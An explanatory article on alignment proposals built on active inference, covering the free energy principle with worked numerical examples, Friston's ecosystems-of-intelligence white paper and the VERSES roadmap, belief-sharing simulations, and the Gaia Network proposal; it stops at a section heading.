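# Alignment proposals built on active inference and how alignment forums received them

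## What is active inference, and why would anyone base safe AI on it?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, whether an animal or a machine, perceives the world and acts in it. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it with many collaborators over the past two decades, at first as an account of the brain. In this theory, an agent has a model of how the world produces what it senses. It reduces the mismatch between the model and its senses through perception, by revising its beliefs to fit its observations, and through action, by changing the world so that its observations fit its beliefs.

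Since 2022 several authors have proposed building AI on this theory because they think such systems would be safer than the usual kind. They are concerned about the alignment problem, which is that a capable AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and nobody may be able to tell from its inner workings. Several of the proposals reached LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people who worry about advanced AI publish and criticise ideas.

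### The free energy principle

Active inference rests on a more general claim, the free energy principle, which holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to organelles, organs, organisms and societies. The system's boundary is called a Markov blanket, a term borrowed from statistics. It consists of the sensory states through which the world affects the system and the active states through which the system affects the world. Air temperature, for instance, affects a person's internal organs only through the skin.

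The engineer Bert de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives the principle from three assumptions: the system and its surroundings change by a regular flow plus random noise, their long-run probabilities stay constant, and a Markov blanket separates inside from outside. Under these assumptions, the states the system controls tend to drift towards more probable configurations and away from surprising ones. De Vries grants that the dynamics do not require the further claim that the inner states encode *beliefs* about the outside.

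That concession matters more for explaining nature than for building machines. An engineer can choose free energy as the quantity a machine should minimise, whatever cells and brains turn out to do. LessWrong's user-written summary of the theory makes the related point that the free energy principle is mathematics, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can test whether a given system meets its assumptions. Active inference is the account of agents that follows from the principle, and it treats choosing an action as a kind of inference.

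### Free energy in a hot room

An agent's generative model is its joint probability distribution over hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. For example, a machine might have to judge whether a room is hot from an unreliable sensor. Three numbers specify its whole model: the prior probability that the room is hot (0.3), the probability that the sensor reads "hot" if the room is hot (0.9), and the probability that it reads "hot" if the room is not (0.2).

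Now the sensor reads "hot". Either the room is hot and the sensor is right (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or the room is not hot and the sensor is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The sum, 0.41, is the evidence, the probability of this reading under the model before it occurred. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the evidence, −ln 0.41 = 0.89 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability that the room is hot given the reading, as 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66.

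With two hidden states this takes a line of arithmetic. It soon becomes impossible. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, where computing the evidence means adding up 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. The agent starts from some belief q(s) about the hidden state s and improves it by lowering the variational free energy F, which for an observation o is

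F = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o, s) )

where p(o, s) is the generative model and the sum runs over the hidden states. Suppose the machine begins with a belief of 0.5 that the room is hot. Then F = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.27) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.14) = 0.94. That is 0.05 more than the surprise, and rewriting the formula shows where the excess comes from:

F = −ln p(o) + KL( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) )

The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the machine's current belief is from the true posterior. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. When the machine moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.66, the divergence falls to zero and F comes down to 0.89. After that, the machine can lower F only by improving its model, which is learning, or by acting to get a different observation.

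There is a third way to write the same quantity, and proponents lean on it most:

F = KL( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The first term, complexity, is the distance the agent has moved from its prior. The second, accuracy, is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and the hot room shows the trade between them (figures rounded separately):

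| Belief that the room is hot | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (ignores the sensor) | 0.00 | −1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.66 (the posterior) | 0.27 | −0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 (trusts the sensor too much) | 0.79 | −0.26 | 1.05 |

A machine that keeps its prior has no complexity penalty but explains the reading badly, while one that moves its belief to 0.9 explains the reading well but changes its belief more than a sensor of this quality justifies.

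### From beliefs to plans

Free energy depends on observations, but a plan concerns observations the agent has not made yet. Parr and colleagues explain that an agent that plans therefore needs a second quantity, expected free energy (G), which scores a plan by adding its risk and its ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uninformative the agent expects its observations to be under the plan. The agent is more likely to adopt a plan with a lower score.

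An active inference agent's preferences are probabilities too. Its prior preferences describe the outcomes it expects to bring about, and they take the place of a reward or utility function. Suppose the machine's prior preference is that the room is not hot, with probability 0.9. If it does nothing, the room is hot with probability 0.66. If it opens a window, that falls to 0.2. Doing nothing has a risk of 0.91, and opening the window has a risk of 0.04. Ambiguity slightly favours doing nothing, at 0.38 against 0.47 for the window, because this sensor errs less often in a hot room. The machine favours the window because its total is lower, at about 0.5 against 1.3 for doing nothing.

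Active inference combines curiosity and goals in a single score, and its advocates count this among its main attractions. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper from the company VERSES, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) rearrange this score, called expected free energy, into expected information gain plus expected value. They conclude that being intelligent partly means being curious.

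### How it differs from reinforcement learning

Proponents usually contrast active inference with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions maximise the sum of a numerical reward over time. The designer or the environment supplies that reward. Active inference has no separate reward signal, and any reward is one more observation that the agent may prefer to others.

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) concede that the distinction between rewards and preferences is in one sense false, since one can read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the reverse. In the hot room, preferring "not hot" at 0.9 to "hot" at 0.1 amounts to a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. But they add that matching a distribution is a different aim from maximising a reward. Suppose the machine also had an air conditioner that was certain to make the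 room cool. An agent maximising that reward would switch it on. The active inference machine would still pick the window, which leaves the room hot two times in ten. That is closer to its stated preference (hot one time in ten) than a room that is never hot, and the air conditioner also scores slightly worse on ambiguity.

Sajid and colleagues also compared the two approaches in FrozenLake, a small grid-world test where an agent must cross a frozen lake. Active inference agents, Bayesian reinforcement learning agents and agents using Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning method) all coped while the environment stayed the same. When it changed, the active inference agent could adapt by planning. When the reward was removed, the active inference and Bayesian agents kept exploring to improve their models, but the Q-learning agent did not. The researchers then let the active inference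 agent learn its own preferences from the outcomes it found it could reach, and noted that it may settle into behaviour that minimises reward. They present the experiments as an illustration of the concepts, and a toy grid cannot support much stronger conclusions.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that if an agent's preferences single out the reward-maximising paths, the standard active inference scheme picks reward-optimal actions only when it plans one step ahead. A later recursive version, sophisticated inference, does so when planning any finite number of steps ahead.

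Forum readers cite a comparison between active inference and control as inference, which rewrites reinforcement learning as a probability problem. The designer adds a yes-or-no variable to the model, meaning "this step was optimal", and makes its probability depend on the reward. The agent then assumes the answer is yes and infers which actions would have made it so. Both approaches turn planning into inference, and LessWrong's summary cites *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) as showing that they are formally equivalent.

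Millidge and colleagues showed a narrower result. They found an exact match between control as inference and a variant of active inference that they built for the comparison, for problems in which the agent sees the state of the world directly. The variant puts goals in the likelihood (how states produce observations) instead of the prior. Standard active inference seeks out information, while control as inference explores only by keeping its actions random. Control as inference also avoids states that are hard to observe, through a term that the standard active inference objective lacks. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge traces the difference to where the goals go. Active inference builds them into what the agent expects, while control as inference feeds them in as evidence.

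Active inference is closely related to optimal control and reinforcement learning, and whether it contains them or is a form of them depends on the formulation. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference. Friston and colleagues instead treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as the special case of active inference in which an agent has a sharp preference for reward and hardly any preference about anything else.

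If a logarithm converts between rewards and preferences, a designer can get either wrong just as easily, which weakens a common safety argument for active inference. Proponents argue that reward functions are hard to write and that an agent given a bad one can learn bad behaviour. Sajid and colleagues claim that active inference bypasses this problem by replacing the reward function with beliefs about preferred outcomes. De Vries adds that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is the right one. But *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) found that researchers had given hardly any attention to how preferences should be specified. Its grid-world test varied how sharply the preferences picked out the goal and whether the agent also had intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed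 best but learned less about how their environment worked.

Millidge and colleagues also point out a drawback of active inference. In the form they study, it uses a single model biased towards predicting that the agent will get what it prefers, so the same probabilities represent both what the agent expects and what it wants. Control as inference instead keeps an unbiased model of the world separate from the goals. In de Vries's formulation of active inference, predictions and preferences remain separate factors of the model, which suggests that a careful designer can keep them apart.

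### The claimed safety advantages

The case for building safe AI on this theory draws on four features, most of which Friston and colleagues present as good design for AI in general:

- An active inference agent holds explicit beliefs about the state of the world, in a form that people could inspect. Friston and colleagues expect the compact representations that free energy favours to be easier for humans to interpret than those of ordinary neural networks.
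- Every belief comes with a measure of confidence, so the agent can report how unsure it is and act to find out more.
- Its preferences take the form of expected outcomes, each held more or less firmly, in place of a single reward to maximise.
- Agents compose into larger agents. De Vries gives the conditions: they influence one another only through their boundaries, settle internally faster than they interact, and jointly keep to a steady state. Friston and colleagues add that agents cooperate by holding part of their generative models in common.

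LessWrong's summary ties the last of these most directly to safety, presenting ecosystems of such agents as a proposed solution to the alignment problem. All four claims concern designs that exist mostly on paper or at small scale. De Vries, who argues for the approach, calls its theoretical case solid and its engineering case "largely unvalidated".

### The forums and their points

LessWrong is a discussion site that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to promote clearer reasoning, and AI risk has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can register and post there. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical work on alignment. Only approved members can post on it directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and AI is among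 its causes. On all three sites, registered readers vote posts up or down, and the net score, called points or karma, appears beside the title. Votes count for more when they come from users who have earned more karma, and any user can cast a strong vote that outweighs an ordinary one, so a score of 20 may come from a handful of people. Comments appear in threads under the post and have their own scores. The score depends on how voters rated a post, not on how many people read it, so a post that divides its readers can end up with the same score as one that hardly anyone opened.

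## What did Friston and his co-authors mean by an ecosystem of shared intelligence?

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, which Friston and colleagues published in December 2022 and revised in January 2024, describes the AI research they would like to see over the next decade and beyond. All twenty authors list VERSES among their affiliations, so the paper also set out where one company wanted the field to go. One of them, Beren Millidge, had pointed out elsewhere that active inference can blur the difference between what an agent expects and what it wants.

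Friston and his co-authors expect advanced intelligence to come from a network of many agents, some artificial and some human, that share what they have worked out about the world. The ecosystem is this network, and they expect it to produce shared intelligence. They think it is misleading to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain, as a single machine that resembles a very clever person, as people often do. In their biological examples, a colony of slime moulds can find its way around a surface, and a school of fish can sense a light gradient over a wide area although each fish detects only the light around it. On this view, AI should advance by connecting agents that each know their own surroundings, whereas the industry mostly adds data and parameters to one model.

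### Intelligence as evidence for one's own model

Friston and his co-authors define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world one senses, which they call self-evidencing. "Evidence" has the same meaning here as in the hot room example. They treat inference, learning and the choice between whole models as one process at different speeds, with learning as slow inference and choosing between models as slow learning.

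An agent's prior preferences describe the kind of thing it is, because they define which observations are normal for it. Some are precise, such as not being eaten or embarrassed. Others are loose. For example, a person may prefer coffee in the morning and still be happy with tea.

Self-evidencing is a very broad definition of intelligence. Friston and his co-authors accept that one can describe everything that exists as gathering evidence for a model of itself. They write that even the inside of a rock in a sense "knows" that its surroundings are cooler than the rock's melting point, although they don't count rocks as agents. A definition this broad gives an engineer little guidance on how to build a capable system, and the authors say that active inference doesn't specify how a particular system should maximise its evidence. Their account of how agents communicate contains most of what an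 engineer could use.

### Six people and an elephant

Friston and colleagues explain communication by asking the reader to imagine being alone in a large dark room. You feel your way around, find what seems to be a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and conclude that the room contains an elephant. If five friends were with you, each touching a different part and calling out what it is, the group would reach the same conclusion much sooner.

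Suppose the odds that there is an elephant are 1 to 10 before anyone touches anything, and each body part is three times as likely to be felt if there is one. One touch raises the odds to 3 to 10, a probability of 0.23. Six independent touches raise them to 729 to 10, a probability of 0.99. The result is the same whether one person makes all six touches or six people make one each and report what they felt.

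Friston and his co-authors add that each person still has a separate model, so the group is not "one brain with twelve hands". The reports help only if the models overlap. Everyone needs the same notion of a trunk and a word for it. Everyone also has to separate what depends on their own position, such as where they are reaching, from what is in the room, since only the second is useful to the others. The parts of their models that all six have in common make up their shared generative model.

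Friston and his co-authors argue that agents that interact for long enough will come to share at least some of their models without anyone arranging it. They reason that the evidence for an agent's model is highest when the world is predictable, and other agents are part of that world. If two agents model things in the same way, each can predict the other. Friston and his co-authors regard this sharing of models as the basis of culture, which they want to extend to artificial agents. They also infer that shared models bring shared goals, which is a separate and more contested step.

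### Messages and addresses

The technical version of the elephant story uses a factor graph. A generative model is a product of simpler pieces called factors. Beliefs about an object might split into what it is and where it is, because knowing one barely helps you infer the other. In a factor graph, each factor is a node, and lines connect factors that involve the same variable. The nodes send each other messages that summarise their beliefs, and the agent's updated belief about a variable is the product of the messages that arrive, rescaled to sum to one. In the dark room, the prior's message is odds of 1 to 10, each touch adds a message of 3 to 1, and multiplying these gives the belief.

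Friston and his co-authors then imagine a vast graph made of many small clusters, each of which is one agent. Messages within a cluster are that agent's own reasoning, and messages between clusters are communication. Two agents can communicate only where their clusters contain copies of the same factor. In principle, any agent could then use every observation in the network, as seen by other agents.

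No agent could attend to all those messages, so each would pick the ones it expects to learn the most from. Friston and colleagues say this selection problem is solved in principle for the simple case. They concede in a footnote that agents who also prefer certain partners can end up in echo chambers.

A message needs to contain the parameters of a belief, including how confident the sender is, and to identify which shared factor it concerns and where it came from. Groups of neurons receive input that is labelled by place, and Friston and his co-authors want artificial agents to have an equivalent, with a modelling language that gives them common concepts and a protocol that carries messages with spatial addresses. They point to the Spatial Web working group (P2874) of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body that issues technical standards. The group was developing open standards of this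 sort when they wrote. They describe building such protocols as the first step towards shared intelligence.

Friston and his co-authors left open whether agents could communicate in unmodified natural language. But they argued that language models do not use or understand English as people do, since AI systems trained to write prompts for those models often produced unintelligible strings. The alternative, a common modelling language, has a drawback they don't discuss at this point, which is that whoever writes it also decides which distinctions the agents can communicate to one another.

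### What happens when simulated agents share beliefs?

The white paper contains no experiment and relies on four earlier works for its claim that the theory of shared intelligence is already established. One of them is *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021), whose first author, Rafael Kaufmann, later co-wrote the Gaia Network proposal. The 2021 paper describes a simulation of two agents on a ring of 60 cells. An agent cannot see which cell it is in, but it has a chemical sensor that returns one bit at each step, and it can observe exactly how far away its partner is and which way the partner last moved. Each agent has two targets that it wants equally, one that both agents share and one of its own. One agent has a good sensor (0.99 on the researchers' scale) and the other has a very poor one (0.05).

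They then switched two abilities on and off. Theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes or intends, let the weak agent work out its own position from its partner's movements. Goal alignment made both agents ignore their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 180 times from random starting points. They measured the weak agent's progress and a free energy for the whole system, which is low when the agents gather around the food.

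| Abilities | Weak agent | System as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| Theory of mind only | Reaches a target faster | No visible improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind | Better than the first two |
| Both | Clear improvement | Best of the four |

The second row shows that understanding a partner better doesn't necessarily produce cooperation. The weak agent became better at understanding its partner and achieving its own goals, but the system did no better because the two agents still pursued private targets about as often as the shared one. Cooperation improved only when the researchers changed the agents' goals.

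Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that alignment emerges from the agents' own dynamics, without anyone imposing it through incentives, but their method doesn't support that well. They set the alignment parameter to 1 by hand, and they admit that the operation "may seem quite artificial". They also chose what the system "expects", which is agents close to the food, so removing the other targets was almost bound to improve its score. The system consists of many copies of the same pair in separate worlds that don't interact. They call their results illustrative and say they did not design the simulations to test hypotheses. They only sketch an extended model in which the two abilities would develop over time instead of being fixed in advance.

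Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo's *Interactive inference* (2022) comes closer to showing agreement that the modellers didn't build in. Two agents repeat a "joint maze" task for 100 trials. At the start, each is unsure of the joint goal and gives a probability of 0.5 to "both agents will press red". Each agent carries its conclusions from one trial into the next. Their beliefs and behaviour gradually converge, and they complete the task most of the time. But the task is already cooperative, so the agents have to agree on which goal they share without either having to give up a goal of its own.

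Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) took communication further in *Federated inference and belief sharing*. They simulated three agents sitting back to back like sentries, each able to see about a third of the horizon. Someone moves around them through nine possible locations, and the agents can tell friend from foe only when that person is close. In one condition, each agent broadcasts its beliefs, and how confident it is in them, to the other two. In the other, the broadcasts carry no information.

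Without communication, the third agent formed a precise belief about the walker's location only at step five of eight, when it saw the walker. With communication, it had formed one by step three. Communicating agents had lower free energy at almost every step, although the first agent did slightly worse at step three, apparently because the others' messages distracted it.

The researchers then removed the common code that let the agents interpret each other's signals:

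- An agent that started without the code learned it almost completely in 32 episodes, by seeing and hearing the same things as a parent that knew it. After the researchers had replaced all three parents in this way, the code had survived nearly unchanged.
- Three agents that all started without a code had developed most of a common one after about 128 episodes. By episode 512 nearly every location had its own signal, except that two locations shared one. This code differed from the original, so the two sets of agents could not have understood each other.
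- An agent that could understand the signals but had not learned to interpret what it saw caught up with its companions in about 64 episodes. When it could not hear them, 512 episodes were not enough.

These results support the idea that agents with a common world can develop a common language. They also show that separate groups may develop different languages, which is the argument for a standard. In all these runs, the agents had no conflicting interests and no reason to mislead each other.

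### The same evidence counted twice

This way of sharing beliefs has a flaw. Suppose the six people in the elephant example report their conclusions instead of what they felt. Each has touched one body part, so each reports odds of 3 to 10 that there is an elephant. If they multiply the six reports together, they get odds of about 7 to 10,000 and become almost certain that there is no elephant. Each report already includes the initial odds of 1 to 10, so the group has counted those odds six times.

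Friston, Parr and colleagues combine beliefs in essentially this way. They note that it differs from ordinary Bayesian updating because agents take on each other's priors as well as each other's evidence. They compare the resulting consensus to a "hive mind". Their agents do not hear themselves, so no agent counts its own belief twice. But the agents started with no opinion about where the walker was, so they had no initial bias to multiply.

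In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) at VERSES simulated agents that shared their beliefs while searching a network of locations for an object, using a sensor that is right 80% of the time. In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13 and could not move, so they could learn nothing new. Their confidence kept rising anyway. For example, if two agents each start at 0.6 and multiply in the other's belief every round, they reach 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, without any evidence. In another simulation, four agents began with a strong and false belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and found nothing, but they still could not rule it out, because the others' messages outweighed their own observations.

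One claimed safety advantage of active inference is that an agent can report how sure it is. But in a network that shares conclusions, its confidence can be high because the agents have been talking to each other.

In Çatal and colleagues' remedy, agents share only what their latest observation implies, the equivalent of calling out "trunk", and leave out what they already believed. With the same starting points, both problems disappeared. Over all combinations of starting points, though, agents that shared observations found the object about as often as agents that shared conclusions, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. The remedy also assumes that each message reports the sender's own observation. If agents relayed what they had heard, the double counting would return unless the messages recorded where each observation came from, which is a better argument for addressed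 messages than the analogy with neurons.

In a larger network, agents may develop several local versions of a shared model. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026), simulated agents exchange messages with their neighbours on a social network, create new things for others to observe, and adopt some of what others create. They form cohesive groups that follow the network's clusters, so which agents share a version depends on how they are connected.

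### Alignment as sympathy

The white paper discusses alignment in a short section on ethics. Friston and colleagues describe the problem as aligning our values with those of hypothetical conscious AI agents, which might become superintelligent. They treat it as part of what they call sympathetic intelligence, the ability of agents to share parts of their generative models, take each other's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to act together.

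Their starting point is narrower than that of most alignment researchers, since a system does not have to be conscious to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Their remedy also has a gap, because an agent can take someone's perspective without wishing them well. They recognize some of this, and say that sympathetic intelligence probably requires avoiding bad equilibria. They mention two. In one, alignment goes too far and a healthy diversity of perspectives disappears. In the other, agents settle into something like the relation between predators and prey, where modeling the prey well makes a predator more effective. The paper does not explain how to keep an ecosystem out of either state.

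Ashby's law of requisite variety, a 1950s principle about control systems, holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. A network that models a complicated world therefore needs members that differ from one another. Friston and his co-authors conclude that their proposed network must protect people's individuality for architectural reasons as well as moral ones. They contrast it with an ant colony, whose members are mostly replaceable copies, and add that every person knows something nobody else knows.

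The argument gives the network a reason to keep a variety of members, but not to keep humans in particular if a variety of artificial members would do. People would be protected for the information they hold, which may run out or become easy to get elsewhere.

Friston and his co-authors are more cautious about power. A network that monitors itself raises the question of who has authority over it, and they ask designers to guard against abuse. They acknowledge that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that technical means alone cannot solve this. They call for some combination of regulation, social policy and ethical norms. They leave open whether a new collective mind would emerge from such a network.

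Friston and his co-authors base their more specific safety claims on the idea that people can inspect an active inference agent's beliefs. They say people could also examine its inferences after the fact and measure its biases, which they contrast with the "black boxes" of current AI. These are a vendor's claims, and the paper reports no test in which anyone inspected such a system and caught an error. VERSES AI's later announcements were more modest. *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026) describes the company's product Genius as designed to generate reliable predictions and decisions under uncertainty in a particular domain. This is a claim about quality, and the announcement offers no measurements. In *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026), a licensee's chief executive went a little further, saying that customers who diversify their AI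 technologies get "greater security and value for money".

The LessWrong summary presents these ecosystems as an answer to the alignment problem, which is a stronger claim than any in the paper's ethics section. It is unclear whether readers on any of the forums ever debated the white paper itself.

### The roadmap and what became of it

Friston and colleagues close with a roadmap modelled on the readiness scales that NASA and the European Commission use for new technology. Stage S0 is ordinary AI, including deep learning. For the four stages after it, the authors gave the following status and timeframes:

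| Stage | What defines it | Theory | Demonstration | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, sentient | Acts on beliefs, seeking both information and preferred outcomes | Established | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will come to believe | Established | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of users and other AI | Established | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
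| S4, shared | Emerges from many S3 agents and people | Established | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

The authors use "sentient" to mean only that a system responds to its senses, and they stress that they do not mean conscious. They equate S2 with what people usually call AGI, and S4, roughly, with superintelligence. The one-year timeframe for AGI is less extraordinary than it sounds because S2 is defined by how an agent plans. A program that plans in this way in a tiny simulated world would qualify, even if it could do little else.

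The roadmap has no start date. Counting from December 2022, S1 to S3 were due between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, and S4 is due at the end of 2030. Counting from the January 2024 revision, S3 was due in January 2026 and S4 is due in January 2032. Either way, S1 to S3 should have arrived by now.

S1 and S2 exist as working demonstrations, as they did when the authors drew up the table. Some commercial use followed. VERSES AI built an active inference model of financial markets for an unnamed investment firm to inform its investment decisions, and in April 2026 the two were still assessing how well such models worked in the firm's existing processes. That is a real setting, but far from the deployment at scale that the roadmap describes. Also in April 2026, VERSES AI licensed Genius and a model called AXIOM to the company Prodigii under a ten-year agreement, for an initial fee of $350,000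 and at least $125,000 a quarter.

S3 was still a research topic in August 2025, when *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* proposed a framework for cooperation between agents. The simulations of S4 involve either a few agents on a ring or small network, or sentries that can signal nine locations, and none includes a person.

On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop its AI research and development, citing limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product development and the time it would need to earn revenue. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The president and the chief technology officer left after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. The company also ended its work for the investment firm and the Prodigii licence, which was less than two months into its ten-year term. The company's stated reasons were mostly commercial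 and are little evidence of whether the theory is sound, but the company that employed the roadmap's authors is no longer working on any stage of the roadmap.

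## How was the Gaia Network meant to work?

Friston and his co-authors described agents that exchange beliefs, but they said little about who would run the agents or why anyone would contribute. Roman Leventov and Rafael Kaufmann, the first author of the ring simulation, proposed an answer on LessWrong on 20 December 2023. Their post, *Gaia Network*, describes an open network of probabilistic models that scientists, companies and AI systems would use to make predictions and test plans. A second post, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, published on 18 January 2024, explains the mechanics through an invented study of maize.

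Kaufmann and Leventov presented the Gaia Network as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by David Dalrymple ("davidad") to check powerful AI against a formal model of the world before it may act. They doubted that one large central project would ever finish such a model. They wanted scientists and businesses to build it piece by piece for their own reasons, and expected safer AI as a by-product.

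### One model for each part of the world

Kaufmann and Leventov compare the network to the Web, with models in place of pages. Each model belongs to a Gaia agent, a program tied to one target in the world, such as a plot of land. A machine-readable description, called the agent's context, identifies the target, lists the sensors or data streams the model can read and the equipment it controls, and maps both onto the model's variables. A target can also be a class of things, such as all farms. The agent for one farm can then take general knowledge from the agent for all farms and send back what it learns.

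The authors gave more everyday examples under the post. An energy agent would decide when to store electricity and when to use it, based on prices, weather forecasts and expected demand. A financial agent would recommend spending that fits its owner's long-term goals. People and organisations could use the network without running an agent, although the authors don't sharply distinguish users from agents, since a Gaia agent might also act as a user.

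A Gaia agent observes its target, updates its model, and then acts or recommends an action, all in one loop. The Open Agency Architecture instead separates building the world model from carrying out plans. Kaufmann and Leventov think many small loops are harder to fool than one large one because each agent keeps checking its model against new observations. This works well for a farm's yield, which the farmer measures at every harvest, but much less well for rare events. A model of the worst flood in a century could be wrong for decades before any observation revealed the error.

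Agents interact through the Gaia protocol, which has the role that HTTP has on the Web. They use it to publish their models, plans and decisions, to find and update shared models, and to ask what would probably happen if someone carried out a plan. HTTP carries any content, but the Gaia protocol sets two conditions. An agent must state its context, and its model must support at least approximate Bayesian inference, so that other agents can read it as a set of claims with probabilities attached. The protocol's designers would consider loosening the second condition to admit models that score possible states without assigning them proper probabilities.

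A Gaia agent does not have to be an active inference agent. An ordinary statistical model would qualify, and the maize study uses one. Active inference matters more in the accounting system, where agents measure the value of information in free energy.

The network would also let several models of the same thing coexist, unlike Wikipedia, where editors have to agree on a single article for each topic. For example, two groups of soil scientists could each publish a model of how fields store carbon, and every other agent would use whichever model better predicted that agent's own observations.

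### The maize study from start to finish

The primer is written as if the network already existed. It addresses a plant geneticist who has developed a new strain of maize and wants to publish how much it improves yields. She has data from eight harvests, on four fields over two years. Two fields grew ordinary maize and averaged 16.25 units, and two grew the new strain and averaged 35.75. She also knows each field's soil quality and each season's rainfall.

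Her model is hierarchical, meaning that specific quantities depend on more general ones. Each harvest depends on the soil, the rain and the strain's average yield. The new strain's average yield depends on the improvement expected from the gene-editing technique that produced it. Researchers who have never heard of her strain may have studied that technique in other crops or places.

She needs a prior for every quantity. For the hypothesis she is testing, researchers commonly choose a flat prior, which rules out absurd values and otherwise favours none, so that they don't build the answer into the analysis. For her background assumptions she wants a strong prior that reflects earlier research. Collecting the numbers by hand from hundreds of papers is so tedious that researchers often borrow a single figure with no uncertainty attached. The Gaia Network would do the collecting for her:

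1. **Annotate.** She adds a label to her code that ties a parameter to an entry in the Gaia Ontology, a shared catalogue of definitions. The rest of her code stays the same.
2. **Draw the prior.** When she runs the model, the Gaia software asks the network for the pooled distribution of that parameter, the weighted combination of all the published estimates, and uses it as her prior.
3. **Run the analysis.** The software updates the prior with her eight harvests and produces a posterior.
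4. **Publish.** She uploads the study to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Gaia saves the posterior of each annotated parameter and sends it to the other studies that use the same one. It also goes to more general models, such as a forecast of global food security. Her harvest data stay with her.
5. **Receive credit.** Each study that takes in her result measures how much it reduced that study's own free energy, and the network records the amount in her favour.

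Every study also has an update chain, a record of all the estimates it has held, in which entries can be added but not deleted. When few studies share a parameter, a new one can shift the others' estimates considerably, but each addition has less effect as more studies join.

The primer's sample code shows how easily the first step can go wrong. It annotates only the yield improvement, which the geneticist is testing and for which she might have wanted a flat prior. She can switch the annotation off to see what her own harvests show. The units are a more serious problem. Her model adds the improvement to the ordinary yield as an amount, but the ontology entry she ties it to is a percentage. In the invented data, the improvement is 19.5 units, or 120 per cent, so a geneticist who copied the code would publish a figure about six times too small. Neither of the protocol's two conditions would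 catch the error.

This is only sketch code, but real studies would have the same trouble, because two fields rarely define a quantity in exactly the same way. Contributors were meant to publish lens models, which translate between one study's definitions and another's. Somebody would have to write and check these, so some of the tedious work the network saves the geneticist would fall to other people.

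### Pooling two studies

These illustrative numbers do not come from either post. Suppose two published studies have estimated the improvement in yield. One found 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the other found 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The second estimate is less precise, so it should count for less.

The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). The weights are 1/25 = 0.04 and 1/100 = 0.01, so the pooled estimate is (0.04 × 20 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = 18. Its variance is 1/0.05 = 20, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5. The geneticist would start from a prior of 18, give or take 4.5, which is slightly more precise than the better of the two studies.

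Suppose her own harvests alone give an estimate of 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The same arithmetic now gives her prior a weight of 0.05 and the harvests a weight of 0.01, so her posterior is 20 with a standard deviation of 4.1.

Pooling in this way assumes that both studies measured the same underlying quantity. If the true improvement varies from place to place, perhaps because one study took place in a dry region, the pooled estimate's standard deviation is too small. If the improvement varies with a standard deviation of 5, each study's variance as an estimate of the average improvement rises by 25, and the pooled estimate becomes 17.1 with a standard deviation of 6.0. In an architecture draft of April 2023, Kaufmann and his team at the company Digital Gaia planned to handle such variation through partial pooling. Each site would keep its own estimate but move it partway towards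 the group's, and further if the site had little data.

This part of the design rests on established statistics. *Bayesian federated inference for regression models based on non-shared medical center data*, for example, describes how medical centres can analyse their patients' data separately and then combine the results, because privacy rules often prevent them from merging the data. The Gaia Network would apply the same idea to thousands of parameters at once, among contributors who may not know of one another.

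### Weights, trust and evidence that comes back

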